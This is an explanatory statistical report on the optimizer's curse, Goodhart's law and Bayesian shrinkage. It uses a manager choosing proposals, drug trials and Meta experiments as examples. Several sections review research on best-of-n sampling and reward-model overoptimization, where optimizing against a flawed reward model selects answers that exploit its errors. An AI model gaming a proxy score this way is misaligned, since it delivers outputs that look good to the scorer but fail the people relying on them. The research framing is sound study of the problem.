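Selection can also occur when there is only one plan. Suppose the manager's assistant rewrites the depot proposal twenty times, scores each new draft with a program, and keeps it only if it scores higher than his current draft. The final draft therefore has the highest of 21 scores, including the original's. If the rewriting makes no real difference and the errors are independent, the final score is too high by 1.89σ on average, the same as if he had chosen the best of all 21 drafts at once. With σ = 30, that is about 57.

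The assistant may not realize that he is selecting. The nth draft has the highest score so far with probability 1/n, so over twenty rewrites he replaces his draft 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/21 ≈ 2.6 times on average. His notes would show two or three improvements in score, even though the plan's true value had not changed.

Repeatedly revising the best-scoring draft can be better than choosing from a list if revisions do change the plan's value, because real improvements can accumulate. But the kept draft's score may be partly luck. If the program never rescores it, every later draft has to beat that lucky score, and a better rewrite may lose. A similar problem could arise in Hu and Tang's experiments when a program tests every round on the same questions. They call this possible effect lock-in and note that it might make a process more cautious while keeping a version chosen partly by luck.

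Anyone who sees only the final draft will think that K is 1. You et al. describe the same problem in research, where an author may try many settings or prompts and report only the best result. They expect the number of attempts to rise as competition increases and AI makes each attempt cheaper. Suppose each of the manager's eight employees writes twenty drafts and submits the one that the analyst's scoring program rates highest. If all the drafts are equally good and the errors are independent, K is 160 rather than 8, and the overstatement is about 80 instead of 43. The hidden drafts add to the overstatement because the employees used the same scorer as the analyst. If they had used one with unrelated errors, their selection would not have inflated the analyst's scores.

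Reinforcement learning involves selection without a list of candidates, because it adjusts a model in small steps toward outputs that receive higher scores. Gao and colleagues compared it with picking the best of n answers by measuring how far each method moved the model from its original behavior. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For the best of n answers, this divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.4 for ten answers and 10 for 60,000.

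Converting an amount of training into an equivalent K doesn't work, because reinforcement learning moved the model much further than picking the best of n did for the same increase in score. The methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at the same score.

Repeated revision can also make a plan worse. Suppose that in every round someone scores the current draft and a new one afresh, and the measured difference between them has a normal error with standard deviation e. Suppose also that every new draft is worse than the current one by e. The new draft then scores higher only if the error exceeds e, which happens about 16% of the time. Hu and Tang calculate that the error averages about 1.53e in those cases, so an accepted draft appears on average to be about 0.53e better when it is really e worse.

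More candidates per round make this worse. With four new drafts and independent errors, at least one looks better than the current draft about half the time, so the average loss per round rises from 0.16e to 0.50e. Extra drafts help in the normal model, but here they are all equally bad and worse than the current draft. Over twenty rounds the reviser would accept about ten changes, each with a higher score than the draft it replaced, and end up with a plan worth 10e less than the original.

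## When the highest score picks a worse plan

When all scores are equally reliable and the errors are normal, the highest-scored plan is the manager's best choice, and a longer list gives her a better winner on average. Neither is guaranteed if some scores are much noisier than others or if the errors have heavy tails. The winner still falls short of its score, and it may also be worth less than the plan she would have chosen from a shorter list.

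### Unequal errors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, gives an extreme example with ten plans. Five plans are worth 10 each, and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and their errors have a standard deviation of 100. All ten scores are unbiased, with independent normal errors. We can calculate the chance that a bad plan gets the highest score as follows.

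1. The highest score among the five good plans averages 10 + 1.16 × 2 ≈ 12.3, and it rarely strays far from that.
2. A bad plan beats 12.3 if its error is above 32.3, or about a third of its standard deviation. This happens 37% of the time.
3. All five bad plans stay below 12.3 with probability 0.63⁵ ≈ 0.10.

A bad plan therefore wins about nine times in ten. On average, the winner scores 99 but is worth −17. Picking a plan at random would give an average of −5.

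Each additional bad plan has its own chance of a large error. The table keeps the five good plans and varies the number of bad ones.

| Bad plans with noisy scores | Chance that a bad plan wins | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 12 | 10 |
| 1 | 37% | 38 | −1 |
| 2 | 61% | 58 | −8 |
| 5 | 90% | 99 | −17 |
| 10 | 99% | 134 | −20 |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 167 | −20 |

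Adding more good plans would hardly help. With twenty good plans instead of five, their highest score averages only 13.7, and one of the five bad plans still scores highest about 90% of the time.

Including plans with noisy scores can lead to a worse choice even if those plans are as good on average as the others. Suppose the analyst has studied five of the manager's proposals carefully, with σ = 10, and made rough guesses about five more, with σ = 100. In both groups the true values average 150 and have a spread of 40. The proposal with the highest score is worth 195 on average if the manager considers only the carefully studied group, but only 176 if she considers all ten. A roughly guessed proposal wins 84% of the time, because rough guesses produce most of the extreme scores. Shrinkage can correct the ranking if she knows which scores are rough.

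### When worse plans have noisier scores

In Yudkowsky's example, the bad plans have the noisy scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyzes the same pattern in answers from language models. A model writes n answers to a question, and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose both groups of scores are normally distributed, and right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more. With few answers, the higher average usually decides the choice. With many, the chosen answer is almost always wrong, because the group with the larger standard deviation produces the highest score.

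To estimate when this happens, they approximate each group's highest score as its mean plus its standard deviation times √(2 ln n). The two are equal when

n = exp(D² / 2S²),

where D is the difference between the means and S is the difference between the standard deviations. In Yudkowsky's example D is 30 and S is 98, which gives n ≈ 1.05, so the noisy plans lead almost from the start. If D is 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.3, the formula gives about 260. This is only a rough guide, because √(2 ln n) is too large at such numbers. With exact averages, and half of the answers right, the highest wrong score catches up at about 2,800 answers. The share of correct choices starts to fall well before then.

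Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a more general result for normal errors whose standard deviation, σ, depends on the plan's true value. If true values lie within fixed limits, then as the number of plans, K, grows, the winner's average true value approaches whichever value has the noisiest scores. To reach a given score, a plan whose true value is one point higher needs an error one point smaller, while a plan whose σ is 10% larger needs an error about 9% smaller, measured in standard deviations. The 9% reduction grows with the score and the one-point reduction doesn't, so a larger σ matters far more at very high scores.

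In the simulations where the scorer made larger errors on worse plans, the highest-scoring of 512 plans could be worse than one picked at random. In one of these failures, the scorer's rank accuracy, or how often it puts two plans in the right order, was still 83%. A scorer can therefore be good at comparing two plans but fail at picking the best of a large set.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Heavy-tailed errors can lead to a worse choice even when every score has the same σ and the errors are independent of the plans' true values. An error above 6σ is more than a million times rarer than one above 3σ under a normal distribution, but only about seven times rarer under the heavy-tailed distribution used in the table below.

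Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider someone who accepts any plan whose score clears a bar and keeps raising the bar. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The error is independent of the true value, and true values have a finite average.
- The error is subexponential. This means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, the reason is almost always that one of them is very large.
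- The true value has a sufficiently thinner tail than the error. For some power p above 1, the chance that a true value exceeds t, multiplied by t^p, becomes negligible beside the chance that an error exceeds t.

Under these conditions, the average true value of the accepted plans falls back to the average of all plans as the bar rises. The proof divides plans into four groups by true value. Suppose true values average zero, the bar is 1,000, and the chance of an error above x falls with the cube of x.

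1. Almost all plans are worth between −10 and 10. A plan worth 10 needs an error of 990 to pass, and a plan worth −10 needs 1,010. The better plan is only about 6% more likely to get one, so the ordinary plans that pass are nearly a random sample. With normal errors and σ = 30, the better plan would be over four billion times more likely to pass.
2. Plans worth less than −10 are uncommon and need even larger errors, so very few pass.
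3. A plan worth between 10 and 990 needs an unusually high value and a large error together. This combination is much rarer than an ordinary plan with one huge error.
4. Plans worth more than 990 could pass largely on merit. But true values have the thinner tail, so such plans are extremely rare compared with ordinary plans that have huge errors.

In the full proof, the boundary of 10 grows slowly as the bar rises. In the limit, nearly all the accepted plans are ordinary plans from the first group, and their average equals the overall average. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be ..."

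They also prove the opposite result for thin tails. If true values have no upper limit and the chance of an error above t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance of one above t as t grows, as with normal errors, the average value of accepted plans grows without limit. This result also requires independence.

Gui and colleagues extend this to choosing the best of K plans with bounded true values. As K grows, the winner's value approaches the highest possible value if errors are normal, but eventually returns to the average if they follow a power law. Other errors, such as those with a Laplace distribution, become less likely by the same factor with each extra unit. A better plan is then more likely than a worse one to reach a high score by a factor that stays the same however high the score, so the winner's value levels off above the average.

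The table compares normal errors with heavy-tailed errors from Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled so that both have σ = 1. The errors are independent. The true values are normal with mean 0 and τ = 1.

| Number of plans K | Winner's score, normal errors | Winner's true value, normal errors | Winner's score, heavy-tailed errors | Winner's true value, heavy-tailed errors |
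|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.1 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.2 | 1.27 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 8.3 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 81 | 0.06 |

With ten plans, the scorer with heavy-tailed errors gives a slightly better winner than the one with normal errors, because most of its errors are small. Of the heavy-tailed errors, 55% are below 0.5 in size, compared with 38% of normal errors. Testing both scorers on sets of ten plans would show almost no difference. With a thousand plans, the heavy-tailed scorer's winner is worth about half as much as its winner among ten. With a million, its winner has a very high score but is worth barely more than a random plan.

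Errors that are independent of the plans' values can eliminate the whole benefit of picking the highest-scoring plan, but they can't make that plan worse on average than one picked at random. If a plan's value rose and its error stayed the same, its score would rise by the same amount, so its chance of winning could not fall. A winner that is worse than random on average is therefore evidence that the errors depend on the plans' values.

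### When a higher score means a worse plan

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, examine how the correlation between score and true value among the highest-scored plans changes as selection becomes stricter. They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation approaches zero, which makes further selection useless, and strong if it becomes negative, which makes further selection harmful. When true values and errors are normally distributed, the correlation shrinks toward zero very slowly and stays positive.

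With power-law errors, the relationship between score and true value can turn negative among plans that pass a bar. Suppose true values lie between 0 and 1, and errors that exceed some large x exceed it by two-thirds of x on average. If the bar is a score of 4, a plan worth 0 needs an error of at least 4 to pass. Among such plans that pass, the error averages about 6.7, and so does the score. A plan worth 1 needs an error of at least 3. Such errors average 5, so the plan's score averages 6 when it passes. The worse plans that pass tend to score higher because they needed larger errors, and the average overshoot grows with the size of the error needed.

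As the minimum score for selection rises in this model, the average true value of the selected plans first increases, then drops sharply and ends where it would have been without any selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the correlation between scores and true values among the selected plans can turn negative once the selected share is about as small as the ratio of σ to τ. If the correlation over all plans is 0.99, selecting less than the top 14% can do harm. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures apply to bounded true values with power-law errors. If true values have a heavier tail than the errors, the correlation among the top plans instead approaches 1.

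In the worst case studied, all scores are unbiased and their errors have the same standard deviation, but worse plans have heavier-tailed errors. As selection becomes stricter, the average true value of the selected plans falls without limit. A manager could not detect this problem by comparing the errors' averages and standard deviations, which are the same for good and bad plans.

### Gao and colleagues' experiment

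The normal model predicts that the chosen answer's true value always rises with its score, but in Gao and colleagues' experiment the true value rose and then fell. The model covers only regressional Goodhart, the loss from selecting on a measure that equals the goal plus independent noise.

The reward model that supplied the true values had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. It compared pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which answer it would rate higher. The smaller models then picked the answers.

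"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" models the chosen answer's true value as d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence and α and β depend on the reward model. The true value rises until d = α/(2β), then falls. The researchers chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true value began to fall at a larger d.

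They attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which selection favors cases unlike those the scorer was trained on. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data, and the reward model would keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Because another reward model supplied the true values, the experiment left out any difference between the labels and what people really want.

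Heavy-tailed noise could also make the curve rise and then fall, as in the table. But if the formula holds for larger n, the chosen answer eventually becomes worse than the model's average answer, which independent noise can't cause, whatever its distribution.

Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models that were modest in size even for 2024. They scored 30,000 random strings of text fragments with each model, and used one to score 16,000 texts written by a language model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with exceptionally high scores, but found only small gains. Since thin-tailed, independent errors would not produce the downturn that Gao and colleagues saw, they think the errors in that experiment probably depended on the answers' true values. They allow for other explanations, including heavier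 tails in the reward models trained at OpenAI, where Gao and colleagues worked.

### What kind of error real scorers have

Work from 2025 and 2026 has focused on how errors relate to true values. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that the two are independent. A heavier tail makes the problem worse when errors are heavy-tailed and independent, but in their model with dependent errors, a lighter tail within the heavy-tailed range makes the true value collapse sooner. If true values and errors both have thin tails, the true value keeps rising even though its correlation with the score vanishes.

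Yano and colleagues tested for dependence directly, using questions whose answers they could check. They used six reward models that rank high on a standard benchmark to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, and in their theory this combination makes large n harmful. The share of correct choices often rose slowly or leveled off as n grew, and in some cases it fell. They also propose a rule that stops generating answers when the scores suggest that more would hurt, which improved results where accuracy was falling.

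Gui and colleagues found fewer failures in a smaller range of n. They studied 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the answers scoring in the top eighth were correct at least as often as average. The other six all involved writing code. With three of the reward models in those six, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered the share of correct programs by 8 to 17 percentage points. Those reward models' errors must depend on whether the programs work, since independent errors could not have made the choice worse than random.

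Thirty-two answers are too few to show what would happen with thousands. A scorer with heavy-tailed errors can look harmless when the number of answers is small, and Gui and colleagues warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of answers tested.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives a more reassuring result for scores whose tails shrink at least as fast as e^(−x^θ) for some positive θ, which is faster than any power law. The highest of n scores then grows at most like a power of ln n, and the paper concludes that picking the best of n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart. This limits how extreme the winning score can be but does not guarantee that the winning plan is good. In Gui and colleagues' analysis, the winner's value still eventually returns to the average when θ is below 1, though very slowly.

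Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, recommend a more cautious selection rule when the scores have a heavy tail. This is practical because it requires only the scores, whereas measuring errors also requires true values. But the scores alone may not reveal the problem. Gui and colleagues found that a simple measure of the spread among top scores did worse than guessing at predicting where a limit on n would help. How often the top-scored answers were correct predicted this very well, as did ordinary rank accuracy.

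When nobody can check whether a goal has been met, the tail of the error distribution is unknown. Maier, Maier and David (2025) therefore argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that a strong Goodhart's law is a plausible default for general-purpose AI systems, and that developers need to limit how strongly they optimize them. Not knowing the tail doesn't make the harmful case likely, and most of Gui and colleagues' combinations showed no harm. However, Maier and colleagues are writing about training, which can optimize a measure much more strongly than choosing among 32 answers does.

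When a reviewer picks the highest-scoring of a fixed number of plans, scoring errors limited to the most extreme scores have little effect on the choice. Gui and colleagues show that a flaw confined to the top share δ of scores can affect the winner of K plans with probability at most 1 − (1 − δ)^K. With fifty plans, that limit is about 0.5% if the scoring program goes wrong only in the top 0.01% of scores, and 64% if it goes wrong in the top 2%.

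## Shrinking the scores toward a prior

Suppose the analyst scores one of the manager's eight proposals at 245. Proposals at her company save 150 on average and few save as much as 245, so luck probably accounts for part of that score. Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse is to adjust for this luck with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Before seeing any scores, the chooser writes down a prior, which is a probability distribution for a plan's true value, and an estimate of how widely scores scatter around true values. Bayes' rule combines these with the plan's score to produce a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible true value given that score. Smith and Winkler recommend ranking the plans by the average of this distribution, called the posterior mean, and choosing the highest.

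### The normal formula

Suppose the prior is normal with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the scoring errors are normal with standard deviation σ. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each true value μ by the probability of getting the score V if μ were the true value. Leaving out constants, the result is

exp(−(μ − m)²/2τ²) × exp(−(V − μ)²/2σ²).

Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. The sum is quadratic in μ, so the posterior is also normal. Its mean is at its peak, where the slope of the exponent is zero:

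(m − μ)/τ² + (V − μ)/σ² = 0.

Solving for μ gives an average of the prior mean and the score, with weights of 1/τ² and 1/σ². This is the same as

posterior mean = m + w(V − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

This is the same w that gave the real share of the winner's lead over the average plan. With m = 150, τ = 40 and σ = 30, w is 0.64, so the score of 245 shrinks to 150 + 0.64 × 95 ≈ 211. The posterior's standard deviation is τσ/√(τ² + σ²) = 24, so the proposal has about an 8% chance of being worth 245 or more.

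Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage because it pulls each score toward the prior mean. Scores below the mean move up, so a score of 100 becomes 118. Noisier scores move further. For example, if the analyst had made a rough estimate of 245 in an afternoon, with σ = 80, w would be 0.2 and the posterior mean 169.

### Why the expected disappointment disappears

Write M_i for the posterior mean of plan i given all K scores, and suppose that the manager chooses the plan with the highest M_i. If her prior and her error distribution are correct, the chosen plan's true value equals its posterior mean on average:

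1. Hold the K scores fixed. The posterior means are then fixed numbers, and so is her choice.
2. Among all the situations that could have produced these scores, the true value of plan i averages M_i. This is the definition of a posterior mean, and it applies to the chosen plan as much as to any other.
3. The chosen plan's true value minus its posterior mean therefore averages zero for these scores. The same holds for every other set of scores, so the overall average is also zero.

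This proof holds the scores fixed and averages over the true values, the reverse of the proof that the highest-scoring plan disappoints on average. Smith and Winkler call this "proper conditioning" because the manager knows the scores but not the true values when deciding.

For the manager's eight proposals, the highest score averages 221. Shrinking it gives 150 + 0.64 × 71 ≈ 196, which is the winner's average true value. The proof doesn't require normal distributions, equal errors or independence, provided that the prior and the error distribution account for any dependence. It also covers any rule that uses only the scores, such as approving every plan that scores above a fixed threshold.

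The guarantee holds only on average over many decisions. If this year's proposals all happened to be worth exactly 150, the winner's posterior mean would still be too high on average. In years when the proposals differed more than usual, it would tend to be too low, and these errors would cancel out over many years.

When τ is very large, w is close to 1 and the posterior means are almost the same as the scores. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* explains how the proof can still rule out disappointment when choosing by posterior mean. If true values really vary that widely, the plans are usually far apart, so errors rarely change the winner and there is little disappointment to remove. With τ = 10σ and eight plans, the winning score is too high by only about 0.14σ, compared with 1.42σ for equally good plans. But if the prior is wide only because the chooser knows little, the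 plans may be close together, and most of the disappointment remains.

### When shrinkage changes the ranking

Shrinkage keeps the scores in order if they all have the same σ, but it can reorder them if some are noisier than others. Suppose a committee marks plans out of ten, the prior mean is 5 and τ is 2. One person read plan A in a hurry, and several people studied plans B and C.

| Plan | Score | σ | Weight w | Posterior mean |
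|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 0.31 | 6.2 |
| B | 7 | 1 | 0.80 | 6.6 |
| C | 6 | 1 | 0.80 | 5.8 |

Plan A has the highest score, but plan B has the highest posterior mean. With σ = 3, plan A would need a score above 10.2 to overtake plan B, and the committee cannot award a score that high.

Choosing by posterior mean also gives better plans on average. For any set of scores, the plan with the highest posterior mean has an expected true value at least as high as that of the plan with the highest score, so the same holds when we average over all sets of scores. The average is strictly higher if the two methods sometimes choose plans with different posterior means.

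In the earlier example of five carefully studied proposals and five rough guesses, the highest-scored proposal was worth 176 on average, or 195 if the manager ignored the rough guesses. If she ranks all ten by posterior mean, the top-ranked proposal is worth about 197 on average. Including the rough guesses now improves her result slightly instead of making it worse, because one of them is occasionally the best choice.

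### The number of plans and Dawid's paradox

The weight w does not depend on K, so the manager shrinks a score of 245 to 211 even if it is the best of a thousand. Many statisticians find this hard to accept, because the usual non-Bayesian methods correct a winner more heavily when it comes from a longer list.

The statistician Philip Dawid pointed out the conflict in 1994. He agreed that the Bayesian calculation needs no adjustment for selection. But he argued that conjugate priors, which statisticians choose because they make the posterior easy to calculate, typically have an "unreasonable determinism property" when there are several unknown values.

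*A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) illustrates the result with simulated drug tests. The true effects had a standard deviation of 1 and the errors a standard deviation of 2, so w was 0.2. Each of 1,000 runs simulated ten drugs. Senn picked a random drug in half the runs and the highest-scoring drug in the other half, then fitted a line predicting true effect from score in each group. The slopes were 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the winners. The winners had higher scores and larger true effects on average, but a drug with a given score had the same expected effect in both groups.

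He explains this by how much information a prior contains. A normal prior with a known mean and standard deviation describes the entire population of drugs, so nine more test results add nothing to it. In *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, Senn (2013) showed how much knowledge this is by simulating 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 true values from such a prior and trying to recover its shape from each sample. Even 1,000 gave only a fair fit. A prior can be vague about any particular plan and still be "infinitely informative" about itself, as Senn (2012) put it in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*.

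Few choosers know that much. If the manager is unsure how good her staff's proposals are on average, the other seven scores help her judge the winner. Senn modeled this with a class of related drugs whose average effect is unknown. In his example, used in the table below, the highest score is 3, the other scores average 1, the prior mean is 0, the total prior variance is 1 and σ² is 0.5. The first column gives the share of the prior variance that comes from differences within the class, and the rest comes from uncertainty about the class average. The other columns give the posterior mean effect of the drug that scored 3.

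| Share of variance within the class | 2 drugs tested | 5 drugs tested | 100 drugs tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 1.27 | 1.01 |
| 0.2 | 1.85 | 1.71 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 2.03 | 2.08 | 2.21 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

When the drugs in a class are all alike, the other scores show that a score of 3 was mostly luck, and with more scores the posterior mean falls closer to 1. If the drugs differ a lot, the other scores can raise the estimate, because they show that the whole class is better than expected. The number of drugs therefore matters again, but only because more scores provide more information about the class. Given the scores, whether the drug had the highest one makes no difference.

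Selection does require an adjustment if all the scores belong to one plan. Senn describes testing one treatment 200 times, splitting the results at random into ten groups of 20 and reporting only the group with the highest average. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for experiments at Meta in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*. The posterior needs no adjustment for selection if each experiment tests a different product change, but it needs one if several experiments test the same change and the analyst uses only the successful ones.

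Ten rewordings of one plan are like repeated tests of one treatment. With τ = σ = 1, the highest of their ten scores is too high by 1.54 on average. Shrinking that score as though each rewording were a separate plan gives an estimate that is still 0.77 too high on average. The correct calculation averages all ten scores and multiplies the distance of that average from the prior mean by 10/11.

### Where the prior comes from

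The most direct source for the prior is the record of similar plans. But a company usually knows the results of only the plans it adopted. If the manager always adopts the highest-scored of eight proposals, the adopted ones are worth 196 on average, while all proposals average 150. Basing her prior on the adopted projects would make its mean 46 too high. Luck also makes past results vary more than true values do, so she would need to subtract the variance due to luck to get τ².

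Smith and Winkler suggest a hierarchical prior, which includes uncertainty about the prior mean itself. The chooser starts with a guess at the mean and revises it using the scores, so each score shrinks toward a weighted average of her guess and the average score. If the manager's guess is 150, with a standard deviation of 20, and the eight scores average 180, that average has a variance of 2,500/8 = 312.5 around the true mean of proposals. The average score gets a weight of 400/(400 + 312.5) = 0.56, and the prior mean rises to 167. The score of 245 then becomes 217 instead of 211. With a thousand scores, the average score's weight would be over 0.99 and her initial guess would hardly matter.

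In empirical Bayes, the chooser estimates the prior from the scores themselves. She uses the average score as her estimate of m. The scores have a variance of τ² + σ², so if she knows σ, she can estimate τ² by subtracting σ² from the observed variance of the scores.

In a reader's example in the comments on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, ten boxes of gold coins are each labeled with an estimate of how many coins they hold. For nine of the boxes, the estimate is off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, which has a variance of 66.5. Their labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The tenth box is labeled 50, which is exact.

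The nine labels have a mean of 48.6 and a variance of 71.5. The estimate of τ² is therefore about 5, which makes w only 0.07, and the box labeled 60 shrinks to 49.4. That is slightly below 50, so the tenth box is the best choice. The nine boxes actually held 45 coins each, and 49.4 was still too high because the nine errors happened to average above zero.

With only eight scores, however, the estimate of w is unreliable because the estimated variance is typically off by about half its value. The manager's true w is 0.64, but estimates between about 0.23 and 0.77 would not be unusual. With a thousand scores, the corresponding range is 0.62 to 0.66.

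Tweedie's formula, named after the statistician Maurice Tweedie, does not require the prior to have any particular shape. Let f(V) be the density of scores, meaning how common scores near V are, and let f′(V) be its slope. If the errors are normal with a known σ,

posterior mean = V + σ² f′(V)/f(V).

To derive this, write f(V) as the average, over the prior, of the normal curves centered on each true value μ. The slope of each curve at V is its height there times (μ − V)/σ². Averaging these slopes over the prior gives f′(V) = f(V) × (posterior mean − V)/σ², which rearranges to the formula.

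At the manager's company, scores near 245 become about 3.8% less common with each extra point. The correction is therefore 900 × 0.038 ≈ 34 points, which gives 211 again. An analyst with thousands of past scores could read the slope from a smoothed histogram without estimating the prior. But the winner has the highest score, and the slope is hardest to estimate there because the histogram has the fewest entries.

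### Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage at Meta

Online experiments suit shrinkage well because a company has records of many past experiments and can calculate σ for each new one. At Meta, Mudd and colleagues estimate the spread of true effects from a curated set of past experiments and usually set the prior mean to zero. With a single normal prior, every experiment with the same σ gets the same weight. The team calls this global shrinkage and compares it with its own method, Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage.

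The hybrid method widens the prior for an experiment whose measured effect is large. In this report's notation, it replaces τ² with (V² + τ²)/4. The table compares the two methods when τ = σ = 1 and the prior mean is 0.

| Score | Estimate with global shrinkage | Estimate with hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 3.24 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 9.62 |

Global shrinkage subtracts more from higher scores, without limit. The hybrid correction is never more than 0.89 in this case, and it approaches zero for extreme scores. Such small corrections to extreme scores are reasonable if a few product changes have much larger effects than a normal prior would allow.

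Mudd and colleagues tested the methods on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. Each experiment had about 940 experimental units, which could be users, advertisers or groups of them. The researchers measured the difference between each estimate from the first experiment and the result of the repeat.

| Method | Average absolute error × 1,000 | Share of 90% intervals that covered the result |
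|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted score | 1.280 | 92% |
| Global shrinkage | 1.121 | 91% |
| Hybrid shrinkage | 1.012 | 91% |

Global shrinkage reduced the average error by 12%, and hybrid shrinkage reduced it by 21%. The repeated experiments also had errors, so even a perfect estimate would have a measured error above zero. The interval figures come from an earlier version of the paper, by Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025). The unadjusted intervals covered about as many results as they should, which suggests that selection was mild in this set. Global shrinkage reduced the successful experiments' estimates too much, which Mudd and colleagues attribute to heavy tails in the true effects.

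They also simulated experiments to see what happens when the prior is wrong. With the correct prior, the errors of global shrinkage were centered on zero however strict the selection. Global shrinkage performed worse when the true effects had a higher mean than the prior. It did worse than the unadjusted scores when the true effects had very heavy tails.

A third simulation selected experiments on two measures, such as clicks and revenue, but estimated the effect on only one. If the two effects are correlated, meeting the selection criterion for clicks is evidence that the revenue effect is real. Global shrinkage did not use this evidence, so it shrank the estimates too much. Hybrid shrinkage had less bias than the unadjusted scores in all of these cases.

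The hybrid method's advantage depends on extreme scores being mostly real. This is plausible for online experiments, where each score is an average over many units and its error is roughly normal. If the errors have heavy tails, extreme scores are mostly mistakes and a good method should shrink them more. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed errors, the highest of 1,000 scores averaged 8.3 and the winner was worth 0.65. Global shrinkage would reduce a score of 8.3 to about 4.2, and hybrid shrinkage only to about 7.9.

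### The cost of a wrong prior

The no-disappointment proof requires the chooser's prior to match the distribution of true values. Suppose the manager shrinks scores with a weight w′ when the correct weight is w. In the normal model, the winner's score averages m + κ_K√(τ² + σ²).

1. Her estimate of the winner's value averages m + w′κ_K√(τ² + σ²).
2. The winner's true value averages m + wκ_K√(τ² + σ²).
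3. The difference between them is the overstatement that remains after shrinkage:

remaining overstatement = (w′ − w)κ_K√(τ² + σ²).

The remaining error grows with the number of plans, K, unless w′ = w. The table uses τ = σ = 1, so the correct weight is 0.5. A chooser who believed that τ was twice its real value, or that σ was half its real value, would use w′ = 0.8.

| Number of plans K | Overstatement without shrinkage | Overstatement with w′ = 0.8 | Overstatement with w′ = 0.2 |
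|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.36 | −0.36 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.65 | −0.65 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.06 | −1.06 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.38 | −1.38 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 2.06 | −2.06 |

With w′ = 0.8, shrinkage removes only 40% of the overstatement at every K. After shrinkage, the estimate for the best of a hundred plans is about as wrong as the raw score for the best of ten. If w is underestimated, the winner turns out better than expected.

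Dawid made this point in his response to Senn's 2013 article, writing that sensitivity to the prior "can be enormously inflated" when someone chooses what to estimate after seeing the data. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* adds that a chooser's prior will generally be wider than the true distribution, because she is unsure what that distribution is. This makes w′ too large, so some of the curse usually remains.

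The error from a wrong prior mean doesn't depend on the number of plans. If the manager uses m′ instead of m but has the right w, her estimate is off by (1 − w)(m′ − m). If she based her prior on adopted projects, and its mean was therefore 46 too high, she would add 0.36 × 46 ≈ 17 to every estimate.

If all scores have the same σ, these mistakes affect the forecast but not the choice. If σ differs between scores, a wrong prior can also change the ranking. In the committee's example, plan B has the highest posterior mean when the prior mean is 5 and τ is 2. Plan A would overtake it if the prior mean were above about 5.75, or if τ were above about 2.65, and a committee member could reasonably hold either belief.

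### Is the prior only a guess?

Readers raised this objection in the comments on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. One wrote that the remedy still depends on earlier estimates of value and uncertainty, so at worst it might hide old mistakes. Another suspected that adjusting the estimates only produces a new set with the same problem. The no-disappointment proof shows that choosing the highest posterior mean creates no new overstatement if the prior is right, which resolves the second concern but not the first.

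Commenting on Senn's 2013 article, the philosopher Deborah Mayo asked what it means for a prior to be wrong. It could be wrong about how someone would bet, or about how often different true values occur. The second meaning is the one that matters to the manager, because the actual frequencies determine whether she is disappointed. Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Abram Demski press the objection further for powerful AI systems, but the prior is partly a guess even for eight ordinary proposals.

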